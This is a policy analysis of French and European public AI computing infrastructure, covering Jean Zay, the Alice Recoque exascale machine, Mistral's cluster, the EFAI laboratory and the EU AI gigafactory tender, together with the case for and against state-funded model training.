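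Aghion said that chip production was extremely concentrated, above all in Taiwan, and that Europe would need public money to find a place in the next generation of semiconductors. Alexandre Sabatou, the deputy who later questioned the government about Lucie, was sceptical. He asked how the proposed investments would create a new industry when Europe made 6% of the world's semiconductors and Nvidia had spent 7.4 billion on research and development in 2023 alone. Neither chair returned to the point. Nobody at the hearing mentioned the 30,000 chips or the assumptions behind them.

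### Alice Recoque, a year late

France's exascale supercomputer has slipped by about a year since the commission asked for faster progress. The commission called it "Jules Verne" and expected it in 2026. The machine is now named Alice Recoque, after a French computer scientist. "Jules Verne" now refers to the consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece that is buying it with EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states finance supercomputers.

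France won the right to host the machine in June 2023. EuroHPC opened the procurement in September 2024, and the buyers held five rounds of talks with bidders between January and June 2025. In November 2025, EuroHPC and the consortium announced that they had chosen Eviden, now called Bull. At that time, GENCI planned to start installation in the last quarter of 2026 and open the machine for production at the end of 2027. In mid-November 2026, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) still described preparations for the machine's arrival in 2027.

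If that date holds, four and a half years will have passed between the choice of France and normal use. The government announced Jean Zay's H100 extension in the same month that France was chosen, June 2023, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. Ordinary users had access to the extension sixteen months later. Extending an existing machine is a much smaller job than building an exascale computer with European partners, but the difference in delivery time matters a great deal when hardware is outdated within a few years.

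GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025), a set of conference slides, gives the full cost as €554 million over five years. EuroHPC and the consortium each pay half. EuroHPC gets computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, and the Dutch and Greek partners will also want a share, so French researchers will get much less than the machine's full capacity.

Alice Recoque will use AMD's MI430X chips for both simulation and AI. GENCI describes it as 94 racks with a 64-bit speed of one exaflop/s, which isn't enough information to work out how many AI chips it holds. As a rough comparison, about 15,000 H100s would supply the same 64-bit speed, which is ten times the number in Jean Zay's H100 partition and half the commission's target for the private sector. If AMD's chips had the same ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed as the H100, which they may not, the entire machine could complete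 a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months. GENCI and its partners are unlikely to reserve the whole machine for a single run.

### The tax credit, the group purchase and the guarantee

The government seems to have adopted neither the tax credit nor the group purchase. According to the Cour des comptes, the computing measures announced in 2025 for a third phase of the government's AI strategy included €100 million to help French cloud providers develop AI services and €70 million for public and private computing capacity. Both sums were already in the budget of an older cloud strategy. The auditors mention no tax credit for rented computing and no joint purchase of chips or computing time. This doesn't prove that both proposals were dropped, but the auditors would probably have mentioned a tax credit.

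The commission had more success with its proposal for a €10 billion investment fund. The government rejected the fund itself, but then announced that Bpifrance, the public investment bank, would invest the same amount in AI by 2029.

France has moved towards guaranteeing use of new private centres but has not yet done so. In June 2025, GENCI, the CNRS and the French cloud company Scaleway announced a partnership to connect public and private computing, but it does not commit the state to buying anything. One of its first users, a start-up working on breast cancer, does its research on GENCI's machines and runs its commercial service at Scaleway. This solves a problem for companies, which cannot use GENCI's free computing time to serve customers.

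Start-ups do at least have the access to public machines that the commission wanted to preserve. According to GENCI's slides, 592 AI projects used the fast route for small allocations between March and October 2025, 81 of them from industry. A further 81 projects received larger, regular allocations, 28 of them from industry.

Until now, the French state has mostly opened its own computers to companies. The Cour des comptes argues that the state can no longer pay for most of the infrastructure itself, so it will have to negotiate access for researchers and others to private computers that public money has helped to build. The planned European AI gigafactories are the obvious test of this. The Cour goes further than the commission, which had wanted public machines for research to keep growing.

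### Private capacity, announced and operating

Announced private computing projects far exceed the commission's target of 30,000 chips. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment over the coming years, mostly for data centres. The largest project is a campus with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, a joint venture of Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund, Mistral and Nvidia. At full capacity, it would use more than thirty times the power of the commission's 30,000 chips, including their servers and cooling.

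None of this capacity is operating. Doan and colleagues wrote that it took at least five years to set up a data centre in France, because of administrative procedures and the wait for a grid connection. The government sent Parliament a bill in April 2024 to speed up the largest projects, but the two chambers had not passed it by February 2025. With a lead time of at least five years, a data centre first planned after the commission's report could not open by 2026, so any quick growth had to come from sites that already existed or were well under way.

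Mistral, France's leading developer of language models, is the most important case. In June 2024 it warned that Europe lacked computing capacity for training. A year later, Mistral and Nvidia announced a cluster in the Essonne, south of Paris, with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its first phase. That would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents, using the same conversion as for Dalia, IDRIS's small Blackwell machine. The first phase alone would exceed the commission's national target and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days.

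The number of those chips running in December 2026 is uncertain, and so is the national total. Smaller private clusters already existed. Scaleway, for example, opened one with 1,016 H100s in 2023, about two-thirds the size of Jean Zay's later H100 partition. Whether France has reached 30,000 depends largely on how much of its first phase Mistral has switched on. If Mistral has installed most of that phase, it now has many times the AI computing capacity of all GENCI's centres combined, and the division of labour that the commission proposed has largely come about without the commission's tax credit or group purchase.

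### Money for Jean Zay's oldest parts

The CNRS's doubts about the money to replace Jean Zay's 2019 partitions seem well founded. The state committed about €280 million a year to its AI strategy in 2023–2025, against €520 million originally planned, and according to the Cour des comptes the funding announced for the third phase is well below even the lower figure. The CNRS also pays Jean Zay's entire electricity bill, an estimated €3.4 million in 2025.

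Replacing the old AI chips with enough new ones to match their speed would be cheap. The machine's 1,832 V100s together have about the 16-bit speed of 230 H100s. At the price per chip of the last extension, which cost €45 million including €5 million from GENCI on top of the government's grant, 230 H100s would cost roughly €7 million. The ordinary processors in those partitions would cost extra.

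The Cour des comptes estimates that demand is more than five times the supply, slightly above the CNRS's estimate. Multiplying Jean Zay's AI capacity by five would take about five more extensions the size of the last one, which would cost some €225 million at the same prices. That is most of what the state has been committing to its entire AI strategy in a year.

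## The case for and against state-funded training capacity

Five more extensions of Jean Zay would strain a French research budget, but they would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on computing every two or three days. Whether France should spend that much, or many times more, depends on what it wants a training machine for. Supporters of public training capacity give several reasons for it, which justify quite different purchases.

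### Autonomy

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission likened dependence on foreign computing to dependence on imported electricity. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies and public services will come to rely on AI.
2. Whoever controls the computing behind it can cut France off or dictate the terms.
3. France therefore needs substantial computing on its own territory.

The commission wanted France to use good systems from anywhere while building a European alternative, and it rejected self-sufficiency as an illusion.

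The United States has come close to restricting some EU members' access to advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales to much of the world, including EU members such as Poland, though not France. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

But public machines run on American chips too. Stan (2026) makes this point about the EU's planned sites in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, and it also applies to Jean Zay (Nvidia) and Alice Recoque (AMD). If anything, GENCI's ties to Nvidia are getting closer. In June 2026, AI Factory France, a service for AI users that GENCI leads, started a joint programme with Nvidia to give companies easier access to computing (ServerNews, *Франция развивает ИИ-инфраструктуру в сотрудничестве с NVIDIA*, 2026).

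Public supercomputers still depend on imported GPUs, but the ones France already owns will keep working if a foreign government bans new sales, whereas a computing service rented from abroad can stop the same day. Owning GPUs therefore gives France a few years to find another supplier.

But a French-owned private data centre in France would provide the same few years of autonomy, so the autonomy argument supports having computing in France without showing that GENCI should own it. The argument also applies more to running models than to training them. A hospital that relies on a model needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, wherever it was trained.

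### Learning to train models

OpenLLM France, the consortium behind Lucie and Luciole, illustrates a different argument for public funding. People learn to train large models mainly by training them, and companies now do most of this work and publish little about it. Without public machines, few people outside those companies would learn how. Universities would struggle to teach the skill, and governments would have to rely on vendors for advice.

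Most users don't need to know how to pretrain a model, because they can adapt an open-weight one (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download). Dragon LLM's financial models took about a fifth of the H100-hours used to pretrain Luciole-8B, plus some time on older chips. A ministry that wants a model to summarise case files should also adapt an open-weight model.

But a team that adapts an open-weight model inherits whatever the original developer put into it. Developers of these models rarely disclose their training text, so the team usually cannot trace a bias to its source or check whether the test questions were in the data. Researchers also cannot learn from a finished model how its abilities developed. For that, they need versions saved early in training and a record of the text the model had been trained on by each point.

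This is a good reason to fund some complete training runs, but they can mostly be small. Luciole-1B used about 0.3% of the annual capacity of Jean Zay's H100 partition, and researchers can study many questions about data and bias with a model of that size. Teams learn less from small runs about the engineering of large ones. A team that had only trained small models might not have known what to do about the instability in BigScience's large pilot model.

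### How far efficiency carries a small machine

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on many tests. According to its technical report, training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Jean Zay's H100 partition could provide that many hours in 80 days. In principle, therefore, GENCI had enough hardware two years ago to train a model close to the frontier.

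DeepSeek's total leaves out the research and experiments before the final run. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. Still, the case shows how much a developer can save with good methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now, or roughly a year's output from Jean Zay's H100s. Two years from now, the H100s could do it in about two months.

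The trouble is that the richest laboratories use the same improvements. Better methods raise what everyone can do with a given amount of computing, and the ratio between a large run and a small one stays where it was. What efficiency does is turn that ratio into a delay:

delay in years ≈ ln(frontier FLOP ÷ public FLOP) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

The author calculated the results below, assuming a sixfold yearly gain, frontier runs that stay at 10^26 FLOP, and equal access to the best methods.

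| Public training run | FLOP | Frontier run is larger by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategic allocation (500,000 H100-hours) | 7 × 10^23 | 140 times | 2.8 years |
| All of Jean Zay's H100s for 118 days | 6 × 10^24 | 17 times | 1.6 years |
| All of Jean Zay's H100s for a year | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5.5 times | 1 year |

A delay of one to three years would be tolerable for many purposes. But that estimate assumes equal access to methods and data, which is doubtful because companies keep many of their methods and most of their data secret.

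### Apertus

Switzerland has run something close to a test of this. Its public supercomputer Alps, in Lugano, has about 10,700 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each is about as fast as an H100 for AI training, so Alps is about seven times the size of Jean Zay's H100 partition. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train the language model Apertus on up to 4,096 of the chips. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

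According to its developers, the larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is 17 times the compute used for BLOOM, perhaps ten times that used for Luciole-23B, and about 7% of that used for a frontier run in 2026. Training it on Jean Zay would have taken a dozen strategic allocations of 500,000 GPU-hours each.

The 70-billion-parameter model performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general tests of knowledge and language understanding, but worse than Alibaba's Qwen models in mathematics and programming. Meta had used about the same amount of compute and released its model 14 months earlier. This counts against the efficiency argument, because 14 months of sixfold yearly gains should have been worth about eight times the compute.

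Some of the shortfall came from the developers' decisions to leave out text from websites that had opted out of AI training and to cover more than a thousand languages. The rest probably reflects data and methods that companies don't share. With as much compute as Meta used, a public team matched Meta's result from the year before, which is respectable. It also published its code, data recipe and intermediate versions, which Meta did not.

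Apertus is most useful to people who need its openness, such as researchers and organisations that have to document what went into a model. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, offered it to business customers from launch. Someone who only wants the best chatbot has little reason to choose Apertus.

### Scale, speed and pooling

Capacity at the largest private sites doubles in well under a year, while Alice Recoque will have taken four and a half years and the state budgets one year at a time. If the aim is to own a frontier machine, the Cour des comptes seems right that the state can no longer pay for most of the infrastructure itself.

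One option is for France to pool money and machines with other European countries. On 2 December 2026, France, six other states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory committed to open science. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says that private partners including Schwarz Digits and AMD will provide €800 million over five years, and that the states plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

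If those are H100-hours, they come to about eight times the yearly capacity of Jean Zay's H100 partition. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million, so EFAI would in principle have enough for one a year. In practice, the hours will probably come from machines in several countries, which cannot work efficiently on a single run. Unless governments buy more chips, pooling will also take hours away from the national machines' present users, and Jean Zay is already full.

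President Macron's target is larger. *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026) reports that he wants Europe to have one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, with part of it reserved for European users, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years. He said this would let Mistral stay in the competition. One gigawatt is about the capacity of the largest single American sites today.

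### Paying for computing without owning it

A government can also subsidise computing that it doesn't own. Japan subsidises both the suppliers and the users. In 2024 its industry ministry pledged up to ¥72.5 billion to five companies, mainly the cloud provider Sakura Internet, towards AI computing centres in Japan. Through its GENIAC programme, the ministry also helps Japanese developers pay for the computing they use to train models. The French AI Commission's proposals for usage guarantees and a tax credit followed similar reasoning.

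Subsidies are faster than public procurement because a company can order chips as soon as it has the money. But the state gives up some control, and it cannot easily reserve a private cluster for a project with no commercial value unless it has bought computing time in advance.

### The AI gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories combine pooling with advance purchase. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced them in February 2025, with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips planned for each site. Their legal basis, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), is less specific. It envisages at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories, the smaller public centres in EuroHPC's network. The largest of these, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, which would imply at least 72,000 to 96,000 per gigafactory.

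Under the regulation, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy access time of the same value. Member states must at least match the EU's share. The private consortium pays everything else, including the running costs.

EuroHPC opened the call for tenders for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. It chose advance purchase, with the public sector as "anchor customer", and hopes to attract more than €20 billion in private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

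Most of the public money has not yet been committed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion in total, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. If EuroHPC divided the first €1 billion evenly among seven sites and the states matched it, each site would get about €290 million, or 6–7% of its cost.

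In late October the organisers moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because no offers had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for contracts this large tend to file at the last moment, but eager bidders probably wouldn't have needed the extra time. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, which would mean the second half of 2028.

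France's candidate is AION, a consortium of Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF, Iliad, Orange and Scaleway. GENCI is among its partners, according to EDF. Accounts of its size differ:

- The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes a 200-megawatt site costing about $10 billion, with computing power equal to more than 288,000 H100s.
- Maddyness (2026) reports a first phase of 100 megawatts and an eventual gigawatt spread over several sites, with the details still open.

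Both descriptions date from before the call opened, and it isn't clear whether AION had filed a formal bid by 3 December. Bull has other chances, since it had already joined a Finnish candidate and is also backing a Czech one, according to Boero (2026) in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.

A site equal to 288,000 H100s would be about 200 times the size of Jean Zay's H100 partition and could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten days at 40% utilisation. The public would get only a small part of that capacity. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. If the EU added the same amount, they would together fund just over 2% of a $10 billion site. Access is proportional to the money paid, so their share would be roughly 6,500 H100-equivalents.

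That is still more than four times Jean Zay's H100 partition, and it would cost less than France and its partners are paying towards Alice Recoque. Half of it would be the EU's and would serve users from many countries. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 15 months on both halves together.

### Who will buy the rest?

European Commission officials justify the programme by citing a "critical deficit" in large-scale computing. But a deficit relative to the United States does not show that customers would pay for more capacity. Jean Zay's users get their hours free, and nobody knows how many they would buy at a commercial price.

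The most pointed criticism comes from Open Future, a European think tank, which notes that the tender lets hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, act as anchor customers. The services they run on that capacity may not be subject to the site's sovereignty conditions. The customers most able to make a gigafactory profitable would then be the American companies on which Europe wants to depend less. Open Future also questions whether European demand will be for very large sites. By building such sites first, the EU is steering its AI industry towards methods that need them.

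The regulation and the tender contain some safeguards. A public governance body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that might threaten the EU's interests. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a timetable for finding more European ones. These rules may help, but they don't produce customers. An operator with half-empty data halls will struggle to turn Microsoft away.

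A larger public guarantee would reduce the need for hyperscalers but cost more public money. If the public sector buys 6–7% of a site's capacity, other customers have to fill more than nine-tenths of it. Even at the ceiling of 17% from the EU and an equal share from member states, two-thirds would remain. The guarantee limits the public's loss, because private investors bear most of the cost if demand never arrives.

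The regulation lets the EU give its access time free of charge to competitively selected European projects that develop open frontier models. This provision could matter more to researchers than the rest of the regulation. If the EU were willing to give one project a large part of its hours, a French team could try a training run far larger than GENCI can support, without GENCI owning the machine.

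### Leaving the frontier to others

Many of these replies support a middle position, in which public computing serves science, specialised models and the independent study of AI, while companies train the frontier models. The French AI Commission's division of labour was similar. The middle position is attractive mainly because it costs relatively little. Meeting the present demand for Jean Zay would take a few hundred million euros, and the users already exist.

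The case against settling for a middle position in AI is that a country would first lose its best engineers, then its say in how the technology develops. In the recitals of the gigafactory regulation, the Council of the European Union describes today's AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models, and argues that the regions able to build the next generation at scale will lead in innovation and attract the best people. EFAI's founders also see a gap in research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and too demanding for academic laboratories.

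The worry about engineers is reasonable, but addressing it doesn't require a frontier machine. Apertus gave its team experience of running 4,096 chips at once, with about 7% of a frontier run's compute. Influence is harder to get without frontier training, because independent researchers can study the internals of a model only if they can obtain its weights, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights to themselves. More GPUs at Jean Zay would not change that, so a state that leaves frontier training to companies would have to negotiate access for its researchers or require it by law.
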